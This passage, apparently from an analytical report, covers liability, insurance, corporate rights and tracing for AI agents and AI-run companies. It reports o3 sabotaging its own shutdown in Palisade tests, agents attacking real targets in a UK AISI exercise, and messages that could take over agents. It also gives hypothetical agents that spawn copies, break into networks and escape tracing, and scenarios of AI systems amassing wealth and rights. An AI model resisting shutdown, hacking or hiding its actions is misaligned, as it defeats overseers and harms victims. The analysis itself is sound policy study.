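The calculation assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about the money it has now. Many real companies have more to lose, because a ruinous judgment would also end a profitable business, and their managers may fear prison or disgrace. Software does not fear either, and its owner could start again cheaply.

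### Dividing one business among many companies

An owner whose company has $10 million would buy the precaution. If the owner divides the same work between two companies with $5 million each, people harmed by one company cannot collect from the other. The precaution then saves the owner $50,000 a year, which is less than its $60,000 cost. With 100 companies holding $100,000 each, it saves $1,000. The owner still has $10 million in the business, and the overall chance of an accident is the same.

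Owners were splitting businesses into thinly funded companies long before AI. In a 1966 New York case, a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. In a November 2026 paper presented on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca points out that AI makes such splitting almost free. He also finds that owners can put a few units of the business in each entity, as the taxi owner did with his cabs, and still keep most of the protection.

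Some creditors can protect themselves from a company with few assets. A landlord can refuse to rent to it or insist that its owner co-sign the lease, and customers who know about the risk can go elsewhere. People who never dealt with the company cannot protect themselves in these ways, so the unpaid losses fall mostly on them.

### When one defect strikes every company

Insurers usually cover small companies by pooling their risks. If 1,000 AI entities each have a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of harm, and the risks are independent, there will be about 10 claims a year, and more than 20 less than once every 500 years. An insurer that collected a little over $10,000 a year from each entity and kept a modest reserve could pay nearly every claim.

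Zucca argues that AI entities are different because many of them run on the same model. Suppose the whole risk comes from one defect in that model, which has a 1% chance of causing claims in any year. The average is still 10 claims a year, but all 1,000 claims arrive in one year out of 100. In that year the insurer would owe $1 billion, about a century's worth of premiums.

Lyons (2026) gives a smaller example from manufacturing in *Arising Out of AI?*. One badly calibrated AI vision system can pass an entire defective production run, so a fault that would once have produced one bad unit can now lead to thousands of identical claims.

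Real losses would probably fall between the two extremes. Copies of a model do not always behave alike, because they get different instructions and their outputs vary. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, agents attacked real targets in fewer than a tenth of the runs. A defect like that would lead to more claims, but not all at once. Claims arriving all at once are more plausible if an attacker finds a message that reliably takes over any agent built on a particular model, or if a developer sends every customer a faulty update on the same day.

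### Minimum capital

A legislature could require a company to have a minimum amount of capital to operate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests something similar for agents, a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance. The name comes from the peculium, a fund that a Roman master let a slave use for trade.

In the example above, the minimum would have to be $6 million to make the precaution worthwhile, which would exclude the twelve-person furniture maker however useful its agent was. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude operators who could easily pay for the expected harm. Shavell also proves that in his model the best minimum is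 always lower than the harm a party could cause, so even a well-designed rule leaves some losses unpaid.

A $100,000 minimum for each company would not stop splitting either, since all 100 companies in the earlier example would meet it. Any minimum Delaware sets for an AIC will matter less if one owner can control many AICs.

Regulators could instead tie capital to risk, as they do for insurers. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. Zucca warns that such a rule can give companies almost no reason to prevent rare failures that they share. Suppose a defect has a 0.4% chance a year of causing $1 billion of harm across the 1,000 entities. There would be no claims in 99.6% of years, which is above the 99.5% threshold, so the entities as a group could satisfy the rule with no capital. Halving the chance of the defect causing harm would reduce expected harm by $2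 million a year, but the capital requirement would still be zero.

### Liability across a group of companies

Zucca's remedy for splitting is to add up liability across all entities under common control. The owner of the 100 companies would again have $10 million at stake in every accident, so the precaution would be worth buying.

*How to Count AIs (2026)* takes a more traditional view. It proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a human-owned legal entity designed for AI systems to run. It favours ordinary limited liability for the owners because corporations and LLCs are the closest comparison. Zucca gives a reason to doubt that comparison, which is that ordinary companies take more effort to multiply. A court could combine the two positions by pooling the assets of an owner's A-corps to pay a victim without taking the owner's house.

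Pooling does not help if the owner only puts $100,000 into the business and takes the profits out each month. It also requires a court to discover that the companies have the same owner, which owners can hide by using nominees. Pooling can't deal with a shared defect either, because the companies that fail together may belong to hundreds of unrelated owners.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a company with $1 million in assets bought $10 million of insurance, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims. A law could require such insurance, as most American states do for drivers.

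Compulsory insurance makes the company more careful only if the insurer can check that a person reviews the agent's actions. If it can, a fair premium is $100,000 with the review and $200,000 without it. The company then spends $60,000 on the review to save $100,000, which is also the better choice for society. Shavell proves that compulsory insurance works better than minimum capital under these conditions. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the company skips the review. The result can be worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company at least has its own $1 million to lose.

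An insurer can probably check which systems an agent can reach and whether a human approves its payments, but it would find it much harder to judge how well the developer trained the model. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to get around part of this problem. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has just raised $10 million, the same amount as a single accident costs in the example.

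### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance also requires insurers that are willing to sell it, and in 2026 many American insurers moved away from covering AI losses. Older business policies did not mention AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. In January the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the industry's standard policy wording, introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes models that produce text or code, so the exclusion would apply to most of today's agents.

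A business may lose insurance cover after using only a little AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. Rosanes also reports 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions up to the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. There were none in mid-2025. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April.

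Despite that title, the records count filings with regulators, not policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover these businesses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer also quoted there, expects some insurers to cover AI for a higher premium instead of excluding it.

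A few insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that CFC added such cover to its intellectual property policy in September. That is unlikely to help the victim of a break-in. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that dedicated AI policies were gaining ground by October, although much of the risk still fell under several traditional kinds of policy.

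Victims can insure themselves too. The timber supplier might have a cyber policy that pays for lost business after a hack. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes how agents are complicating insurers' definitions of a hack. Even if the policy paid, the supplier would be paying for the furniture maker's risk through its own premiums, and the furniture maker would have no more reason to be careful.

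### Making the developer pay

If one defect can affect 1,000 companies, the developer is best placed to prevent it. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The lender decides how carefully to check borrowers, but the investors take most of the losses. People harmed by AI are in the investors' position, except that they never agreed to the risk or set a price for it.

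Suppose each of the 1,000 entities has $100,000 and a defect causes $1 billion of harm. Together the entities can pay $100 million, leaving $900 million unpaid. Zucca concludes that the developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the unpaid amount. If nobody else can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full $1 billion, presumably because customers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see.

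Zucca's benchmark is the rule that lenders who sell their loans this way must keep at least 5% of the risk. A developer that kept 5% of the unpaid loss would owe $45 million. Better testing that cost $3 million a year and cut the chance of the defect from 1% to 0.5% would save society $5 million a year in expected harm, but would save the developer only $225,000. Zucca says that developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause, so their incentive to pay for such testing may be similarly weak.

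Making developers liable for the full harm would correct this only if they could pay for it, because the formula min(K, H) also applies to them. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said insurers cannot afford to pay for a mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers also lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

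OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive would not spread the loss to anyone else, but it could keep money available for victims. This is close to Zucca's condition that developers hold capital against defects in their models. Large developers may be able to raise that capital, but a small team that gives its model away probably could not. Lawmakers would then have to choose between restricting free models and leaving some of the people they harm unpaid.

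## How property and contract rights could turn into wider power

A company with a great deal of money can use it to influence the law. Critics of AI personhood fear that private-law rights (the rights to own property, make contracts and sue) would let AI systems do the same. In this scenario, an AI system would earn and keep money, then spend it on computing power, human labour, lawsuits and lobbying. It would then claim further rights, which would help it earn more.

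*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) concludes that almost any right for AI is a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. The name echoes Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that enjoys resources so much more than anyone else that a strict utilitarian would have to give it everything. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that rights exist to free their holder from control, so every right people give AI reduces their control over it. Unlike companies, AI systems can also argue for their own rights, and people find them easier to think of as human. Hoel expects some AI systems to use any right they get to press for the rest.

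The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already described most of these steps in *Human Indignity* (2018). He starts from Bayern's argument that software can control an LLC under existing law. In his view, that law would not stop someone from forming a company whose software aimed to subjugate humanity through legal means and political influence.

Companies take some of these steps every day, while others have never happened.

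### Earning money and keeping it

Software that controls a company can leave earnings in the company, but an owner can usually take them out. An AI system could build up wealth against the wishes of every human involved only if a court accepted a company without members or a legislature let AI systems own property.

Yampolskiy worries about how long such wealth could grow. He calculates that $1 million would grow to $1.6 trillion in 150 years at the past century's rate of return, which works out to about 10% a year. He notes that this ignores inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the $1.6 trillion would be worth about $19 billion in today's money, and taxes would reduce it further.

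Ordinary companies can also exist indefinitely, but their shareholders want dividends, and the shareholders' heirs want to spend their inheritance. A company without owners could reinvest all its profits. But it would first need a profitable business, and there is little evidence yet that an AI system can run one alone. Luna had not made a profit by August, even with a human owner's help.

### Buying computing power and labour

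The next step requires almost no change in the law. Any company can rent servers and hire people, and Luna already chooses workers for Andon Labs to employ.

Money can increase an AI system's capacity unusually directly, by paying for more copies of it. A law firm that wins more work has to recruit and train more lawyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human expertise takes years to develop and cannot be copied, whereas another copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. Suppose an agent earns enough each month to pay for its own server and set up one more copy. If every copy did equally well, there would be more than 1,000 after ten months. In practice, the copies would compete for the same customers, so each one's earnings would probably fall long before then.

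Suppliers can also interrupt the process. Luna runs on Anthropic's model, so it can have more copies only if Anthropic will sell it the service. An agent using a freely downloadable model would not depend on a developer in this way, but it would still need someone to rent it a server.

### Lawsuits, lobbying and elections

A company can sue, and Yampolskiy assumes that it can also act as its own lawyer. He imagines a superintelligent program using a company to overwhelm people with claims, much as hackers knock out a website by flooding it with requests. American courts make this harder than he suggests, because they generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, who risks sanctions for filing baseless claims.

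Threatening to sue is easier than suing, because a company does not need a lawyer to send a threat. If software sends 10,000 threatening letters and one recipient in 100 pays $1,000 to avoid a lawsuit, the company collects $100,000. Some human-run companies already make money this way from dubious patents, but software can write the letters faster and more cheaply.

Companies can also lobby and spend money on elections. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on companies' own campaign spending, as Atkinson (2022) explains in *Frankenstein's Baby*. Yampolskiy overstates the ruling by saying that it permitted unrestricted corporate donations to politicians. Companies still cannot donate directly to candidates for federal office, but they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates. Hoel points out that an AI system in charge of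 a company could do the same. Federal law bars foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending, but it does not mention software.

Copying can get around legal limits on how much each donor may give. Until 2019, New York treated every LLC as a separate donor, so property developers could give many times the limit through dozens of LLCs. The state then began to attribute an LLC's donations to its owners. That would not work for a company without owners, so the state would have to restrict its donations directly.

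There is good evidence that corporate money can influence policy, although the evidence comes from companies that humans run. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping regulation and public attitudes. An AI system would not need political ambitions to do something similar. If someone told it to maximise profit, it would have the same reason as a human manager to lobby against an expensive rule.

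### How American corporations gained constitutional rights

American corporations are the main precedent for using wealth to gain new rights. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to protect freed slaves, forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. California's 1879 constitution let individuals, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay the tax and argued that it was a person under the amendment.

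The dispute reached the Supreme Court twice. In the first case, in 1882, Roscoe Conkling, who had served on the committee that drafted the amendment, represented the railroad. He told the justices that the committee had changed "citizens" to "persons" to cover corporations. *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie* explains that historians later examined the journal he had used as evidence and found that the committee had made no such change. The railroad settled that case before the Court decided it.

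The second case was *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite said that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the amendment applied to corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The written opinion avoided the question and ruled for the railroad because state officials had wrongly included the value of its fences in their tax assessment.

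Waite's remark survives in the headnote, a summary that the Court's reporter prints above an opinion and that has no legal force. The reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, was a former railway president. He asked Waite to check the wording, and Waite replied that it gave the remark "with sufficient accuracy". Waite left Davis to decide whether to mention it, since the Court had avoided the constitutional question. The headnote therefore reported Waite's remark accurately, although the Court had not decided the point. These letters cast doubt on the account in *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, which calls the summary "wildly inaccurate" and raises the possibility of "something more nefarious" than a mistake.

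In 1888 Justice Stephen Field, citing *Santa Clara*, wrote for the Court that corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. By 1897 the Court took this for granted. Atkinson finds that the Court never explained its reasoning in any detail.

Atkinson does not think corporations gained these rights by accident. For years, the same lawyers had represented corporations and Chinese immigrants before sympathetic judges in California, using each set of cases to broaden the meaning of equal protection. They argued that a corporation was simply a group of shareholders, who did not give up their constitutional rights by investing together. This challenged an older view that a corporation was like a child of the state, which could supervise it more strictly than a human being. On the day it decided *Santa Clara*, the Court also ruled for a Chinese laundry owner in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* and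 said that equal protection covered all persons. Atkinson thinks this broad reading explains Waite's remark.

Historians disagree about how much corporations gained at the time. Between 1868 and 1912 the Court ruled on 312 cases about corporations' rights and only 28 about the rights of African Americans, but these figures count losses as well as wins. Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux, whose work Atkinson discusses, call the protection corporations received "very limited" because they often lost. Field himself upheld special safety rules for railroads in 1888. Atkinson replies that recognition as persons helped corporations claim other rights later. The Court protected corporate spending on political campaigns as speech in 1978, and in 2014 it extended a religious freedom statute to companies.

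### From corporate rights to rights for AI

This history is evidence for part of the critics' argument. After wealthy litigants had pressed for them for years, courts gave corporations rights that no legislature had clearly voted for, and gave very little explanation. Ehrett (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that lawyers could make a plausible case for AI personhood by analogy with these decisions.

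Public opposition might not prevent this. In *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the think tank Aguirre leads, cites a June poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI to always remain a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. But the railroads were unpopular too. A speaker at California's constitutional convention compared them to "Frankenstein's baby", and a lawyer for the counties complained that the state "grovels at the feet of its creatures". Judges' views may matter more. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support for expanding legal personhood.

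The analogy with corporations is also incomplete. The railroads' lawyers relied on the rights of human shareholders. An AIC with a human owner could make the same argument, but a company with no members could not, because it would have no shareholders whose rights a law could infringe.

An argument based on the audience's rights would avoid this difficulty. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, explain that Character.AI's free-speech defence against Garcia relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway did not accept this defence, but if a court did, it would not matter whether the speaker had any rights. OpenAI has since invoked free speech in its defence to a lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, and in spring 2026 xAI told a federal court in Colorado that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, were protected speech.

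Companies made all these claims for their own benefit, which supports the view that human owners would gain most from AI rights. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to corporate rights, which increased the power of capital over workers and voters, and call robot rights a smoke screen. For now the evidence fits their account better than Hoel's prediction that AI systems will pursue rights for themselves. But if an owner wins constitutional protection for an AI-run company and later loses control of it, the software would benefit from that protection.

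Su and Teo suggest in *Can AI Agents have Rights?* that as AI agents become part of everyday social life, pressure may grow for the law to recognise what they do, even without lawsuits by wealthy companies. This is plausible, but the law can recognise an agent's acts without giving the agent rights, as the American statute on electronic contracts already does.

### Votes for entities that can copy themselves

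Elections depend on nobody being able to manufacture voters. Yampolskiy argues that software with civil rights could reproduce almost without limit and would quickly make human votes inconsequential. Brakel makes the same point about the principle of "one person, one vote".

Creating enough voters to swing a close election could cost little. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 presidential election. If every company had a vote and cost $70 to form, the lowest price LoPucki found, a program could create 80,000 voters for $5.6 million. A legislature could try to give all copies of a system a single shared vote, but it would need a rule for deciding when two systems were copies, and anyone who wanted more votes could try to avoid that rule by making each copy slightly different.

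Companies, however, have owned property for centuries, and neither that nor more than a century of litigation over corporate rights has let them vote for Congress or the president. A few towns in Delaware do let companies that own property vote in local elections. In 2018 one property manager cast 31 votes in a referendum in Newark, Delaware, on behalf of companies he controlled, and the city then changed its rules. This is a small example of the copying problem, but it suggests that lawmakers can deal with the problem once they notice it.

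The step from owning property to voting is therefore the most speculative part of the chain. Brakel also worries that, even without votes, AI systems with a right to free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost, and might sue to overturn rules such as a requirement to label AI-generated content. Corporations in the United States already have free speech rights, contrary to Brakel's claim that corporate personhood stops well short of free speech, so AI-run companies there might be able to bring such lawsuits without any new rights.

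### Losing influence without any new AI rights

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose most of their influence while keeping the vote. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Pay for human work accounts for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, much as some states funded by oil revenue do now. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

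In this account, companies would hand decisions to AI because competitors that did so were faster and cheaper. This could happen even if AI systems did not seek power and had no rights, so banning AI personhood would not remove the competitive pressure.

Property rights for AI could still make the outcome worse. In the milder version of the scenario, people lose their jobs and economic influence but still live well, because they own capital or receive money from the government. If AI systems could own capital, less of the income from capital would go to people. People would then rely more on redistribution, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on the state for their income have less power over the state.

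The oil states are evidence that governments can become less responsive when they do not need their citizens' taxes. The rest of the argument is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has been stable for over a century, so the decline they expect would break with the past.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas people who see a threat usually organise against it. Bans on AI personhood give his objection some support. Yampolskiy thought in 2018 that such laws were unlikely to pass, but Idaho and Utah have since passed them, and Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with bans. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers this kind of backlash "virtually inevitable".

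Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Whether resistance succeeds may therefore depend on how early it starts. Bans on AI personhood are relatively easy to pass because few businesses currently need AI systems to be legal persons. Laws that stopped companies from replacing workers would meet much stronger opposition.

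### Taking rights back

A legislature can withdraw a right that exists only by statute. If Delaware created AICs, it could later stop registering new ones. It could also require a human to control every AI system, as Hoel and Aguirre recommend.

Constitutional rights are much harder to remove. Atkinson notes that Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed an amendment in 2019 to limit constitutional rights to natural persons. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and hers has not passed. The Constitution also gives some protection to property a company already owns, because it requires compensation when the government takes it. A state could dissolve a rich AI-run company, but it would probably face a long and expensive lawsuit first. These obstacles are a reason to set limits before such companies become wealthy.

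Some scholars dispute Hoel's claim that rights inherently mean a loss of control. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that private-law rights would reduce conflict between humans and AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider a harder case, in which the law recognises some AI systems as natural persons with a right to continued existence. They conclude that American law would still allow a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation that mattered for safety, provided that it suspended the system and saved its state for a restart, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

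If that is right for a natural person, it should be even easier to stop an AI-run company that has only private-law rights. But a court's permission helps only if officials notice the danger in time and can reach every copy, including those on servers abroad. Switching off the software would also not undo any law or court ruling that its company had already paid to obtain.

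## Telling which AI agent acted, and for whom

A victim cannot sue, and a regulator cannot switch an agent off, without knowing whose agent acted. Identification also affects how careful firms are. In the earlier example, human approvals would cost $60,000 a year and prevent $80,000 of expected harm. A firm would save money by skipping the approvals unless victims could trace more than three-quarters of break-ins to it.

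*How to Count AIs* opens with a story about how tracing could fail. A user lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small free models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home internet has been used to access a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models shut down long ago, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection.

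### Why AI agents are hard to tell apart

A human employee has one body and one continuous memory, while an AI model is a set of files that can run as thousands of copies at once, each with its own instructions. Copies can hand tasks to one another or to different models, and some exist for only a few seconds. A long-running agent might get a new model, new instructions and new stored memories until nothing of the original remains. Researchers have only a limited ability to read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so examining those numbers does not settle which copies belong together.

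It is also often unclear whom an agent acts for. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that several parties shape what an agent does: the company that trained the model, the host that sets its standing instructions, the developer that built a product around it, and the user who gives it a task. If a passenger tells an airline's agent to find a cheap flight, the agent serves the passenger but follows the airline's rules. The paper treats the passenger as an outsider dealing with the airline.

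Few of these parties have much reason to make tracing easier, since anyone who might be liable can benefit from a confusing record.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI system's act to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banks' identity checks link payments to people. "Thick" identity picks out an AI agent as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agent itself. The paper counts a system as having a goal if it tends to act in ways that bring about a particular result, whether or not it feels anything.

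Thin identity is not enough when humans cannot prevent the harm. The paper compares an AI agent to a shop worker who attacks a customer. The law may make the employer pay, but it also punishes the worker, who could have prevented the attack by not committing it. Owners of AI agents similarly cannot check every decision without losing most of the benefit of having an agent.

A penalty works only if it falls on the right target. The paper uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either of them prospers, punishing one is useless, and Anna can give Betty all her money before a court seizes it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Likewise, whether copies of a model should count as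 one agent or several depends on whether they share goals.

The evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when its instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models care about the survival of their copies as well as their own. But if a few words can change the behaviour this much, the models' goals may not be stable enough for thick identity.

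### How an A-corp would tie acts to an owner

The paper's proposed A-corp, a human-owned company run by AI systems, would deal with thin identity through disclosure and digital signatures. Founders would have to disclose who owns the A-corp and publicly record any change in ownership. The AI manager would sign the company's contracts and payments with its private digital key. A public registry would hold a matching key, so a bank or supplier could check a signature in a fraction of a second, as web browsers already do with websites.

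The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One copy might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. If the second tried to spend more, the payment would fail. Each signature would lead back through the token to the A-corp and its owner, even if the copy that signed no longer existed. The A-corp could not escape a signed contract by arguing that the copy had disobeyed.

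Requiring a certificate works better for contracts than for break-ins. A seller can refuse an unsigned order, but an agent can break into a computer without signing anything. Under the paper's rule, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. If a court applied that rule to hacking, it would protect the A-corp's owner. A legislature would need to add that an A-corp also answers for unsigned acts by agents it runs or pays for, and victims would have to trace those acts by other means, such as server billing records.

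### Why AI systems might sort themselves into coherent units

For thick identity, the paper relies on property rather than testing each system's goals. Every AI agent needs computing power to run, and most tasks need money. If agents can lawfully hold these only through an A-corp, the agent with the main key has a strong reason to be careful with it.

Suppose that agent has to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen offers to help. If the first agent shares the main key, the copy may spend the money on the wrong flight. The first agent could not sue to recover the money, because the law would recognise only the A-corp. It would do better to give the copy a token with narrow permissions, perhaps only to book a taxi to the airport, and add powers as the copy proves reliable. If the first agent were confident that a copy shared its goal, it could safely give that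 copy far more control.

Some managers will misjudge this, and their A-corps will waste money or pay damages until they can no longer afford computing power. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the surviving A-corps will be those whose most powerful agents share the same goals. A court could then treat each A-corp as a single agent without knowing how many copies it contained, and an order to pay damages would take away resources that those copies needed.

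The prediction assumes that the AI manager can use the company's money for its own goals, but humans own the A-corp and can withdraw that money. The paper concedes this in a footnote and suggests that owners might let a successful manager spend some of it, as a kind of salary. If the owners instead withdraw the profits every month, the manager has little to protect.

Lawsuits may also come too late to matter. They can take years, and an agent whose only goal is to complete an order by Friday loses nothing from a later judgment.

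Competition also does not reliably remove harmful companies. An A-corp whose agents all share a harmful goal is coherent, and it can survive if its victims rarely sue. A badly organised one might do $2 million of damage before it fails. An agent could also behave well for years while building up assets, then use them against people. *How to Count AIs* replies that courts could seize the assets, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from. Both replies are untested, because the A-corp exists only as a proposal.

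### Identifiers, registers and logs

Most practical proposals aim only at thin identity. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues for a principle of visibility, under which developers and regulators should be able to follow what agents do. This would help them spot problems, intervene and find out whether their rules work. Kolt recommends tools that others had proposed, including identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

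Existing technical standards do part of this job. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, they can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. A register could fill this gap. The paper describes a plan by Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
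- Standard registration also records the agent's function, deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return.
- Full registration adds a bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a procedure for resolving disputes.

Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the database does not link what a system later does to its entry and probably leaves out most agents. A draft law in Vietnam would link software to its owner or manager. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

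Logs matter most once a case reaches court. Kolt points out that AI agents, unlike human agents, can record their activities automatically, which helps establish what caused the harm. A court would also need to know which instructions and permissions applied at the time, and that nobody had edited the record since. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that would record the version of the rules in force, the decision to allow or refuse each act, and a digital fingerprint of the data the agent received. An independent body would run the register, so that nobody had to rely on a company's word about its own agents. Delaware's draft bill also requires logs, but each AIC would keep its own.

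Kolt warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. A court would have to be equally cautious about the reasoning that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent cannot find enough oak. It pays $200 to hire a sourcing company's agent and gives it a token to read suppliers' public stock lists until Friday. The second agent starts 12 copies of itself. One copy breaks into the timber supplier's inventory system and reassigns the boards. All 12 shut down within an hour. The supplier discovers the damage on Monday.

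| Record | What it would help prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's server log | When the intruder entered, what it changed and which internet address it used | Who ran it |
| Cloud company's customer record | Which account rented the server at that address | Whether someone had stolen the account |
| Agent identifier | Which copy broke in and which agent started it | Who answers for that agent |
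| Registration | That the sourcing company deployed the agent | Whether the company was careless |
| Token | That the furniture maker's agent hired the second agent only to read public lists | Whether it gave other instructions elsewhere |
| Activity log | The instructions the copy received and the steps it took | Whether its written reasoning explains its conduct |
| Payment records | Who paid for the work and who received the money | What those people knew |

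The supplier's own log would give it only an internet address and perhaps a cloud account that someone has since closed. The full set of records would let it identify the sourcing company, and the token would help the furniture maker show that it had authorised only a search. The messages between the agents could undermine that defence. If the purchasing agent wrote that it needed the boards by Friday whatever it took, a court would have to decide whether the token or the message described the real assignment. Liability rules would then determine who pays.

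The identifier is useful only if it connects the copy to the agent that started it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes listing each new agent under its parent, with permissions no wider than the parent's, and keeping the entry after the copy is gone. Banning the copy would achieve nothing, because the sourcing company could start another. If the sourcing company were an A-corp, damages would leave less money for every later copy.

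### Finding the human behind an AI-run company

The registration might lead only to a company whose owners are hidden. *How to Count AIs* notes that the certificate that creates a Delaware LLC does not have to name the company's owners. By early 2026, the US Treasury had also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

Under anti-money-laundering rules, a company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Most definitions are based on shares or voting rights, although people can control a company without holding shares, as Knobel explains in *Beneficial ownership definitions*. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) sets out his view of companies that AI controls. A founder who programs a company to buy gold below a certain price still controls it. A founder who leaves every decision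 to an unpredictable AI system does not, though the law could still count them as the beneficial owner because they own the company. But if someone asks a freely available agent to make money and it sets up a company that the person neither owns nor controls, the law could not count them as the beneficial owner on either ground.

Knobel would therefore count any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. Registers would need information about bank accounts and payments as well as copies of passports. In the oak example, this test could identify whoever receives the sourcing company's profits. But a landlord and an employee also benefit from a company, so the law would have to distinguish profits from ordinary payments. A company that reinvested everything might have no beneficiary.

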